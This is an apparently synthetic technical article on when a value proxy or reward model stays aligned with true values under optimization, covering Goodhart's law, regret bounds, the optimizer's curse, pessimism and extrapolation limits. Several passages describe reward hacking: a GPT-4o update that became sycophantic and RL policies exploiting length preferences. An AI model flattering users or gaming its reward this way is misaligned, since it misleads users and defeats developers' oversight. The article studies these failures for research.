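# When Agreement Between a Value Proxy and True Values Survives Optimization Pressure

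## Whether agreement on known cases holds where an optimizer goes

In machine learning and AI alignment theory, a value proxy is a function that scores options in place of what people actually care about. Developers usually train it to reproduce people's judgments of example cases. An optimizer then searches for options with a high score. Nothing confines this search to the cases people judged, so a proxy that closely matched their judgments on those cases may be badly wrong about the option the optimizer finds. How wrong it can be depends on what else one can assume about the values, the proxy or the search.

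### A small example

Let V(x) be the true value of an option x and U(x) the score the proxy gives it. The error e(x) = U(x) − V(x) is positive when the proxy overrates an option. Developers fit U to V, or check U against V, on only some options, which make up the training region S. The reference distribution is the probability distribution that produced those options. For a language model, it is usually the distribution of the model's responses before optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses r* for V and r̂ for U, while *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses G for V and M for U.

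Suppose the options are numbers and V(x) = x − 0.02x⁴. A developer draws training options uniformly from the interval S = [−1, 1], observes V there without noise, and fits a straight line by least squares. With plenty of data, the line is U(x) = x − 0.004. Its uniform error, meaning the largest absolute error on S, is 0.016, while V ranges from −1.02 to 0.98, so the two curves would be hard to tell apart on a graph of S.

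Now an optimizer picks from a wider interval. U increases across the whole interval, so the optimizer always chooses the right-hand end, x̂, where U is highest. The best available point, x*, is the one with the highest true value V. Regret is the true value lost by choosing x̂ instead of x*, or V(x*) − V(x̂).

| Options available | x̂ | U(x̂) | V(x̂) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0 |
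| −2 to 2 | 2 | 1.996 | 1.68 | 0 |
| −3 to 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 1.38 | 0.36 |
| −4 to 4 | 4 | 3.996 | −1.12 | 2.86 |
| −5 to 5 | 5 | 4.996 | −7.50 | 9.24 |

Searching outside S helps at first, and the option at 2 is better than anything the developer saw. The best point on the widest interval is near 2.32 and has a true value of 1.74, which is 0.76 more than an optimizer confined to S could reach. But past about 3.7, the chosen option is worse than an average draw from the training data, and neither the score nor a held-out test would reveal this. Testing a million new options from S would only confirm that the error there never exceeds 0.016.

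### How developers learn and optimize a reward model

Much of the experimental work on this problem concerns language models, where the proxy is a reward model and the options are responses to a prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the usual procedure. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer takes a language model, adds an output that gives each response a single number, and treats that number as U. The Bradley–Terry model then turns scores into a predicted preference:

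P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

For example, if U scores response *a* 2 points above another response, the formula predicts that people prefer *a* about 88% of the time. Training adjusts U to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences in score, comparisons determine U only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect the ranking when the optimizer only ranks responses to one prompt.

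There are two common ways to optimize against the result. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that its responses score higher. Most implementations in 2026 subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If π is the policy (the probability the trained model gives each response y) and π_ref is the reference policy, training tries to maximize

average of U(y) under π − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

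where KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when π puts much probability on responses that the reference model almost never gives. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact solution: π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(U(y)/β). With β = 1, a response that scores 3 points above another gains a factor of about 20 in relative odds; with β = 0.5 the factor is about 400. Some authors set a cap in place of a price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, maximize the proxy subject to a divergence of at most K, and find that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of the logarithm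 of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler. It draws N responses from the reference model, scores each with U, and returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of returned responses towards high U.

### Measures of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure selects for high U. For best-of-N, the obvious measure is N. The other common measure is the divergence from the reference policy, which applies to any method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the square root of this divergence as a distance.

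Many researchers have computed the divergence for best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, drawing more samples can at most make the good one certain to be selected, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when every individual response is improbable and N is not too large.

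An older measure, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power*, doesn't require policies. It is the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes converting this fraction to bits by taking its negative base-2 logarithm, so the second-best of eight outcomes has a fraction of 2/8, or two bits.

These numbers do not convert neatly into one another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-N for the same change in reward, and they advise against using divergence to compare methods. A policy can diverge a lot in ways unrelated to reward, and a well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially with little divergence.

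The interval example also simplifies how divergence works for a language model. The uniform distribution on [−1, 1] gives no probability to the region beyond 1, so any policy that puts probability there has infinite divergence, and every finite budget keeps the policy inside S. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to practically every string, so "outside the training region" mostly means a region that the training data sampled too thinly to test.

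### Goodhart's law and its extremal variant

Economists described a version of this problem long before reward models existed. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. Gao and colleagues trace the best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

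In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made it validate nearly anything a user wrote, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of his course that a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the primary rewards. The new model did well on offline benchmarks, and testers in the A/B trial preferred it. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy.

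Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure, over-optimization, from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the task it trained on, whereas an over-optimized model gets better at the proxy, even on held-out data, while the proxy diverges from the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting for high U also selects for the noise separating U from V, so the selected option's true value falls short of its score. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the observed relation between U and V no longer holds. In the causal variant, an intervention on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher alters grades without anyone learning more. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the selection on U.

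Regressional failure is unavoidable with an inexact proxy, but it can be mild. Gao and colleagues show that if true value and noise are independent and both normally distributed, expected true value still rises with the score, at a rate equal to true value's share of the score's variance. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score adds half a point of true value on average. A fall in true value requires another cause, and they expect extremal failure to be the main one behind the falls they measured. The interval example contains no noise, no intervention and no adversary, so its failure is purely extremal.

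Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the model is too simple for the relationship. For example, a learner may assume a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and selection then favors points in the region where those terms matter. The table above shows an instance, in which the quartic term contributes at most 0.02 on S but 12.5 at the chosen point. Gao and colleagues describe a likely counterpart in reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

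The other way a proxy can fail is through a change in regime, where the proxy matches true values in the observed region but the world works differently elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. On the interval, suppose V(x) = x up to 2 and x − 10 beyond it. The line U(x) = x then fits S with no error. An optimizer choosing from [−5, 5] still picks 5, where the true value is −5, instead of 2, where the true value is 2, so the regret is 7.

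In principle, more data from S can fix the first of these failures. A developer who knew from some other source that V was a quartic could recover it exactly from five noiseless observations. If each observation had an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, however, it would take about 17,000 observations to estimate the coefficient 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. An error of that size, multiplied by 5⁴, would still shift the estimate of V at the chosen point by about 6. No amount of data from S would reveal a change in regime at 2.

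### Why agreement on S implies nothing outside it

Let x₀ be any option outside S and H any positive number. Let W equal V everywhere except at x₀, where W(x₀) = V(x₀) + H. The two functions agree on S, so people judging options in S give the same answers whether V or W is the true value function. The training procedure therefore receives the same data and returns the same U, and the optimizer picks the same point. If that point is x₀, U must differ from V or W there by at least H/2, because V and W differ by H. H can be arbitrarily large, so even perfect agreement on S does not bound the error at the chosen point.

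An isolated spike would be odd in anyone's values, but requiring V to be smooth, in the sense of having derivatives of every order, does not exclude one. Let b(x) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − (x − x₀)²/r²)) within a distance r of x₀, and zero elsewhere. This is a smooth bump of height 1, and V + H·b agrees with V outside it. With x₀ = 5 and r = 4, the two agree on all of [−1, 1]. To rise by H within a distance r, the scaled bump H·b needs a slope of at least H/r somewhere. A numerical limit on its slope therefore bounds H for a given r, which smoothness alone does not do.

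Statisticians call this the problem of extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, point out that the distribution of the data does not determine a function's values outside the region the data cover, which makes extrapolation "impossible without additional extrapolation assumptions". They sort the assumptions in use into three kinds: global parametric assumptions, such as that the function is linear everywhere; constraints on the function's behaviour that carry over from the observed region, such as monotonicity or periodicity; and mechanistic assumptions, which rest on a physical law or a causal model. Engineers can use laboratory measurements of gravity to launch a rocket because they know the mechanism, but a drug trial in adults is a much weaker guide to infants.

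The argument with W shows only that disagreement is possible, not that it is likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation between proxy and target on a reference distribution does not establish that maximizing one maximizes the other, but also that it does not follow that every proxy turns harmful under optimization. Marklund and colleagues come closer to showing that disagreement is likely. They treat the true values and the environment as random rather than chosen by an adversary, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes virtually any fixed objective over outcomes does catastrophically badly. Avoiding this with a better objective would take a prohibitive amount of information about V, though limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also works in their model. Their conditions are also assumptions, since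 a pessimistic conclusion about the chosen point needs premises about what lies outside S, just as an optimistic one does.

The assumptions that could support a bound fall into six families. The first four concern the functions. The first limits how fast V and U change with distance (the greatest rate at which a function changes is its Lipschitz constant). The second is that V and U are analytic, so that their values on a small interval determine them everywhere. The third restricts V to a class of limited capacity, with too few functions to include both V and a troublesome W. The fourth is that value has a known structure, for instance that it is a sum of contributions from separate features. The fifth restricts the search, keeping the optimizer close enough to the reference distribution that errors which are small on average there remain small where it goes. The sixth is that errors among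 options from the reference distribution become rare fast enough as they grow that a search of moderate strength will seldom find a large one.

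## Kinds of agreement and the loss of value each allows

An assumption about the error e is useful here only if it limits regret, and a short piece of algebra connects the two. Add and subtract the proxy's scores at the best point x* and the chosen point x̂:

V(x*) − V(x̂) = [V(x*) − U(x*)] + [U(x*) − U(x̂)] + [U(x̂) − V(x̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because x̂ has the highest score. Dropping it gives

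regret ≤ [V(x*) − U(x*)] + [U(x̂) − V(x̂)]

Regret is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. If the error is no larger than ε at any available option, regret is at most 2ε. This bound can't be smaller without further assumptions, because if the best option is worth 2ε, another is worth 0, and the proxy scores both at ε, the optimizer may choose the one worth 0. An optimizer that only gets within δ of the top proxy score can lose up to δ more.

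On the widest interval in the earlier table, U overrates the chosen point x̂ by 12.50 and the best point x* by 0.58, so the inequality allows a regret of 11.92. The actual regret is 9.24. The difference of 2.68 is the amount by which x̂ outscores x* on U, which is the bracket we dropped. The error bound ε has to hold at every option the optimizer can reach, so the uniform error of 0.016 on S guarantees a regret of at most 0.032 only if the optimizer stays in S.

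Errors also add up when an agent collects reward over many steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a uniform bound on the difference between two reward functions also bounds the difference in what any policy earns under them, and therefore bounds the regret from optimizing one instead of the other. If a reward t steps ahead counts for 0.95^t of an immediate one, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 0.2 over a whole run, which allows a regret of up to 0.4.

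Overrating is more dangerous than underrating, because a single overrated option can be enough to cause a bad choice, while underrating does little harm as long as one nearly best option is scored accurately. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove that for any option x, regret is at most V(x*) − U(x) plus the largest overrating of any option. Suppose U scores the best option 100 points too low, correctly scores a runner-up that is only 0.1 worse, and overrates nothing. Regret is then at most 0.1.

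### Errors that are small on average

Training and testing usually control the average error, which is a much weaker form of agreement. Suppose there are a thousand options, with true values from 0 to 9. The proxy scores 999 of them exactly but overrates the last, which is worth 0, by 10. The mean error is only 0.01, yet the maximizer picks the overrated option, because it scores 10 and the best option scores 9. The resulting loss is 9 points. A developer who checks a hundred options at random has a 90% chance of finding no error.

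An option with probability p under the reference distribution can have an error of up to 1/p times the average. Here the maximum is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the error in the example is the largest possible for that average.

A proxy can fit well on average and still lead the optimizer to a worthless option, even with unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over every option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the options are doses from 0 to 1. True value rises linearly to 1 at a dose of t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at a dose of 1. The analyst fits a line through the origin. With t₀ = 0.99, the slope is 0.995 and the mean squared error is about 0.003. The optimizer chooses a dose of 1, where the model predicts a value of 0.995 but the true value is 0. Moving t₀ closer to 1 reduces the average error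 further, but the true value of the chosen dose is still 0.

They admit that such a cliff is contrived, but argue that realistic problems have many more dimensions in which such errors can occur. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, and built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a fitted model to estimate the outcome of each assignment, gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem ranged from 22% to 75%. (The researchers behind one of those estimates have since produced others that do not depend on a model of outcomes, and these also show gains.) Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimized a decision on an estimated model, 53 evaluated the result with a model of the same family, and 25 of those justified this by citing the model's accuracy.

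### The same ranking

Zero regret does not require accurate scores. If U = V³ and V runs from −10 to 10, the error reaches 990, but cubing preserves order, so x̂ = x* and regret is zero.

This stops working when the options have uncertain outcomes. A gamble with even chances of V = 3 and V = 0 is worth 1.5 on average, less than a certain 2. But the cubes average 13.5 for the gamble and 8 for the certain option, so an agent maximizing the proxy picks the gamble. An agent's reward function is nearly always applied to uncertain outcomes, since the agent maximizes an expected total.

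*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem about which changes to a reward function preserve the order of all policies in a given environment. The changes, alone or in combination, are multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding "potential shaping" (a bonus for entering a state that is subtracted on leaving it), and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Cubing is not one of these changes. The method removes such differences between two reward functions, rescales what remains and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies alike, and worst-case regret, as a share of the range of true returns, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

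Ordinary distance between reward functions lacks this property. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank every policy in opposite order. In 49,152 randomly generated pairs of rewards, one of the STARC distances correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for an older measure called EPIC. That STARC distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, sampling gave an estimate of about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0.

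An almost perfect ranking, on the other hand, guarantees very little. If a proxy ranks a thousand options correctly except that it puts the worst one first, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order. The proxy agrees with V on 99.8% of comparisons, yet the optimizer picks the worst option available. Reward models are usually tested by pairwise accuracy, which, like any other average, can be high despite a severe error.

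### Flat peaks

Sometimes regret is far below 2ε. Let V(x) = −x² and U(x) = −x² + 0.1x on [−1, 1]. The uniform error is 0.1, so the general bound on regret is 0.2. But U peaks at x = 0.05, where V is only 0.0025 below its maximum. V is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small shift in x barely lowers it.

Suppose V has a single peak and its second derivative is at most −m everywhere, the slope of the error never exceeds g in absolute value, and x̂ is not at an edge. The slope of U is zero at x̂, so the slope of V there is at most g in absolute value, and regret is at most g²/(2m). With g = 0.1 and m = 2, this bound is 0.0025. Halving g cuts the bound to a quarter.

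The condition concerns the slope of the error, not its size. An error of −0.1 within 0.44 of the peak and +0.1 from there outwards has the same uniform size as before, but the optimizer now chooses a point 0.44 from the peak and loses 0.19, almost the most that the general bound allows. A fit that looks close on a graph may or may not meet the condition.

### The optimizer's curse

So far the errors have been fixed. Suppose instead that they are random and unbiased, so that each option's score is right on average over repeated measurements. Selection still favours positive errors, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. U(x̂) is always at least U(x*), because x̂ has the highest score. The average of U(x*) is V(x*), which is at least V(x̂) because x* has the highest true value. Therefore the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

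Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their main example has three options whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average overestimate of the winner for different gaps between neighbouring true values. The figures come from their 2007 correction, because a faulty simulation had made most of the original figures too low.

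| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When there is no gap, the overestimate is largest, but regret is zero because all three options are equally good. In this unbiased setting, average regret can't exceed the average overestimate, but it can be much smaller. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, treats overestimation and regret as separate objectives and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about. For example, shrinking every score towards the group average by the same factor corrects the forecast but doesn't change which option is chosen.

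The effect also occurs when a language-model system proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the average overstatement as (1 − h²)·σ·κ, where h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that is real, σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and κ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws for n candidates. With ten candidates, κ is about 1.54, so if half the variation is real and σ is 2 points, the measured gain is on average about 1.5 points too high. Accepting only changes that look like improvements makes the overstatement worse when most changes are harmful. If a change lowers true performance by 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the change passes about 16% of the time, and its measured effect in those cases is on average 1.53 points too high.

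Noise harms the choice itself when some options have much more of it than others. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe a learner that must choose using records of past actions, some tried often and others rarely. Suppose each record has noise with standard deviation 1. One action is worth 1 and has 100 records, so its average is accurate to about 0.1. Fifty other actions are worth 0 and have one record each. The highest of those fifty estimates is about 2.25 on average, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a worthless one more than 99.9% of the time, even though every estimate is unbiased.

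Fresh data removes the curse when noise is its only cause. If we pick the winner using one sample and evaluate it using another, the second estimate is right on average. But as Bastani and colleagues point out, this fails when the model is systematically wrong, because a second model of the same kind, trained on new data, will overrate the same options.

### Maximizing a lower bound

The asymmetry between overrating and underrating suggests a remedy, which is to optimize something that never overrates. Let L be a function with L(x) ≤ V(x) at every available option, and let x_L be the option where L is highest. Then

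V(x_L) ≥ L(x_L) ≥ L(x*)

so regret is at most V(x*) − L(x*), the gap between truth and lower bound at the best option. How loose L is anywhere else doesn't matter. A usual way to build L is to subtract from U an allowance Γ(x) that is at least as large as the error at x. The gap at x* is then at most 2Γ(x*). Jin and colleagues prove the version for sequential decisions, where regret is at most twice the total allowance along the path of the best policy.

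If Γ is three standard deviations in the example with fifty barely tested actions, the good action now scores about 0.7, and a worthless one would need a measurement above roughly 3.7 to beat it. The learner then chooses correctly more than 99% of the time. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies this rule of subtracting a multiple of each option's standard deviation. Earlier work had proposed the rule after showing that picking the highest estimate is not optimal.

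Pessimism helps only if the developer knows which scores to doubt. In the example of a thousand options with one flaw, if the developer knows which option is suspect, subtracting 10 from its score and nothing from the others removes the regret completely. If the developer knows only that some option may be off by 10, they have to subtract 10 from every score, which does not change which option scores highest.

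Agreement on S permits V to be arbitrarily low at any point outside S, so without a further assumption L is minus infinity there and the optimizer never leaves S. Jin and colleagues get a usable allowance by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. A known Lipschitz constant can also provide one.

Buckman and colleagues let the learner apply only a fraction α of the allowance for uncertainty. Their bound on regret is (1 + α) times the uncertainty at a near-best policy, plus (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty of any policy, plus the gap in value between the near-best policy and the best one. If the uncertainties are 0.1 and 5, and the near-best policy is the best, the bound is 5.1 with no pessimism (α = 0) and 0.2 with full pessimism (α = 1). They argue that the figure for no pessimism is realistic, because most tasks have many bad policies, few good ones, and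 too little data to tell the value of most of them. That is a judgement about typical tasks rather than a theorem, though researchers have often seen policies' values overestimated in this way in deep reinforcement learning.

They had no good estimate of uncertainty for neural networks, so they used a cruder penalty on departing from the policy that collected the data. Pessimistic methods for sampling from language models face the same difficulty in estimating uncertainty. The penalized learner mostly did well on four small video games, imitating good data and improving somewhat on poor data. In Freeway, one of the games, it barely improved on imitation, while the learner without any penalty came close to optimal play at some settings. The crude penalty also remains however much data arrives, so the learner may never reach the best policy.

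### Agreement in direction

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combines pessimism with a geometric notion of agreement. The agent moves among finitely many states by choosing among finitely many actions. Each policy has a list, η, of how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never randomize. A policy's expected return is η·R, the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. A reward function therefore acts as a direction, and the best policy is the point of the polytope furthest along it.

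Agreement between the true reward and the proxy is then measured by the angle θ between their directions, after both are projected onto the space the polytope occupies. If θ is zero, the two rank all policies the same way. At 90 degrees they are unrelated, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) places almost all pairs of reward functions near 90 degrees.

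Suppose an optimizer starts inside the polytope and climbs the proxy by the steepest route. At first it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and true reward also rises as long as θ is below 90 degrees. When the optimizer hits a face, it has to turn and slide along that face. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance, and moving along the new path may lower true reward. True reward can therefore rise and then fall even though both functions are linear.

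Their main theorem identifies the steps that are safe. Let A and B be two policies. Some reward within angle θ of the proxy ranks A above B if and only if

[J(B) − J(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

Here J is the return under the proxy, R₁ is the proxy reward, and MR₁ is its projection. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance from A to B, and ‖MR₁‖ is the largest possible gain per unit. A step at angle φ to the proxy can be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward, so it can lower the true return when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ.

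The stopping rule is therefore to halt at the first step whose proxy gain per unit falls below sin θ times the maximum. If the gain per unit only declines along the path, as in steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path. The worst case is taken over all true rewards of a given magnitude within θ of the proxy.

Suppose θ is 30 degrees, so that the threshold is half the maximum rate. The optimizer reaches a face that turns it 70 degrees away from the proxy's direction. The proxy would still rise at 34% of its maximum rate, but this is below the threshold, so the optimizer stops. Continuing would have lowered the true reward at 17% of its own maximum rate if the true reward's direction lies 30 degrees to the far side of the proxy's, but raised it at 77% of that rate if it lies 30 degrees to the near side. In the second case, stopping forgoes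 that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues generated gridworlds, random environments and decision trees, drew pairs of reward functions, and blended each pair to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. It never fell when the rule was applied with the correct angle, but the rule caused an average loss of true reward of about 10% in random environments, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary gridworlds and 44% in gridworlds with a cliff. In random environments the median loss was about 0.1%, while some runs lost nearly all the true reward and others gained. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

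A small angle gives no protection without the stopping rule, because the angle is also an average over all the entries of the reward function. Suppose V assigns 5 to 500 options and −5 to another 500, and U matches V except that it assigns 5.5 to one of the bad options. The angle between V and U is 3.8 degrees. An unrestrained optimizer puts all its probability on the misvalued option and loses 10, the entire range of V. Steepest ascent from the uniform distribution first removes the probability from the other bad options. The rule then stops it, because the remaining proxy gain per unit is 0.3% of the maximum, below the 6.6% threshold. Probability is now spread almost evenly over 501 options, 500 of them good, so the expected loss is about 0.02.

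All of this requires knowing θ or an upper bound on it. If the true angle is larger than the developer believes, true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. But the angle depends on rewards for states and actions that the training data may not cover, so bounding it with evidence from S also requires an assumption about V beyond S.

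## Limits on how fast values can change

The most direct way to carry agreement on S to options outside it is to limit how fast U and V can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two options differ by at most L times the distance between them. Let L_U and L_V be the constants of the proxy and the true value, let ε be the uniform error on S, and let s be the option in S nearest to x, at distance d. Then

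|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ |U(x) − U(s)| + |U(s) − V(s)| + |V(s) − V(x)| ≤ ε + (L_U + L_V)·d

With ε = 0.01, both constants equal to 1 and d = 0.1, the error at x is at most 0.21. If every available option lies within 0.1 of S, regret is at most twice that, 0.42. If the optimizer can also choose anything in S, the limit falls to 0.32. Some option in S lies within 0.1 of x*, so it is worth at least V(x*) − 0.1 and scores at least V(x*) − 0.11. x̂ scores at least as high, and its true value is at most 0.21 below its score, so it is worth at least V(x*) − 0.32.

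The error bound can't be smaller without further assumptions. Let V(x) be −L_V times the distance from x to S, and let U(x) be ε plus L_U times that distance. U and V differ by ε on S, and each satisfies its slope limit. At distance 0.1, with the numbers above, U is 0.11 and V is −0.1, so the error is exactly 0.21.

A better learning method would not get around this. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, build their predictions on the McShane–Whitney extension theorem, which describes everything a slope limit leaves open. Suppose the developer knows V exactly at a finite set of data points a, and V has Lipschitz constant L. Define

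lowest(x) = the maximum over a of V(a) − L·d(x, a)

highest(x) = the minimum over a of V(a) + L·d(x, a)

Both functions fit every data point and stay within the limit L, and every other function that does so lies between them. The gap between them at x is at most 2Ld, where d is the distance from x to the nearest data point. If V is zero at all the data points, the gap is exactly 2Ld, and any single guess at V(x) is off by at least Ld for one of the two functions.

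The lowest extension is never higher than the best value in the data, so a cautious optimizer that maximizes guaranteed value, as in the previous section, will always pick the best option already observed. A slope limit can show that an unfamiliar option is not too bad, but not that it is better than the best one observed.

### What further derivatives add

If curvature is limited, the slope at one point can be used to bound values further away. Suppose again that S = [−1, 1], with an error of at most 0.01 on S, and that the second derivative of the error never exceeds 1 in size. Comparing the error at the edge of S with the error 0.2 further in shows that its slope at the edge is at most 0.2. At distance d beyond the edge, the error is then at most 0.01 + 0.2d + d²/2.

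| Distance beyond S | Bound if U and V have slopes of at most 1 | Bound if the error's second derivative is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 8.01 | 8.81 |

Matching a few more derivatives helps a lot near the data but hardly at all far away. If U and V match at the edge in value and in their first k − 1 derivatives, and the k-th derivative of the error is at most M, Taylor's theorem limits the error at distance d from the edge to M·d^k/k!. With M = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.005 for k = 2 and 0.00017 for k = 3. At d = 4, the bound is 8 for k = 2, rises to 10.7 for k = 3 and k = 4, and doesn't drop below 0.3 until k = 10.

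Curvature limits also give a cautious optimizer a reason to leave S. In the quartic example from the first section, V is 0.98 at the edge of S with a slope of 0.92, and its second derivative is at most 0.96 in absolute value between 1 and 2. These facts guarantee that V is at least 1.42 near x = 1.96, where its true value is 1.66.

### Kernel norms

Kernel methods replace the slope limit with a limit on a function's overall size and roughness. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two options are, such as exp(−|x − x′|) on the number line. Each kernel defines a space of functions with a norm. For this example, ‖V‖² = ½ ∫ (V(x)² + V′(x)²) dx, where V′ is the slope of V and the integral is over the whole line.

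Let U be the function with the smallest norm that fits the data exactly. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the standard bound:

|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(‖V‖² − ‖U‖²) ≤ P(x)·‖V‖

P is the power function, which depends on the kernel and on where the data lie, but not on the observed values. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) has a short proof. In the kernel's space, the value of a function at x is its inner product with k(·, x). The error V − U is zero at every data point, so it is orthogonal to the kernel functions centred there. Subtracting any linear combination of those functions from k(·, x) therefore leaves the inner product with the error unchanged. P(x) is the length of the shortest remainder such a subtraction can leave, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound.

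P(x) is also the standard deviation of V(x) given the data under a Gaussian process, a common statistical model of an unknown function. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves a version for noisy observations, in which the standard deviation of a new noisy observation equals the largest error over all functions of norm 1, with the noise counted as part of the function.

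For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), with data throughout [−1, 1] including the edges, P(x) at distance d beyond the edge is √(1 − e^(−2d)). This is 0.43 at distance 0.1, 0.93 at distance 1 and 0.9998 at distance 4. Even without data, |V(x)| is at most ‖V‖ everywhere, so at distance 4 the data improve the bound by only 0.02%. Adding points inside [−1, 1] doesn't help, because with this kernel only the nearest edge point affects the prediction outside.

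Something similar happens with any kernel whose similarity fades to zero with distance. For a fixed data set, P(x) approaches √k(x, x), its value with no data, as x moves away from the data. With the Gaussian kernel, adding data in S does extend the useful range, because every function in the kernel's space is analytic.

### How much data a bound needs

One response is to enlarge S until every option is close to it. If the options fill a cube with sides of length 1, covering it to within 0.05 in each coordinate takes ten points per axis, or 100 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. If ε = 0.01, both constants are 1, and distance is the largest coordinate difference, the error is then at most 0.11 everywhere. With straight-line distance, an option that is 0.05 off in each of ten coordinates is 0.16 away, and the bound rises to 0.33.

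In one dimension, keeping the error small takes few data points. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) proves that a simple neural network that fits the data exactly with the smallest possible weights is never steeper than the function it learns, so L_U is at most L_V and needs no separate assumption. With m evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1, the error is at most 2L/m, or 0.02 for 100 points and L = 1. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Randomly placed points leave larger gaps, which increase the bound by a factor of about log m.

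The kernel bound requires the same coverage. For kernels of finite smoothness on a bounded region, *Rapid Approximation Prediction for Kriging* (2026) bounds the power function using the fill distance, which is the greatest distance between any option in the region and its nearest data point.

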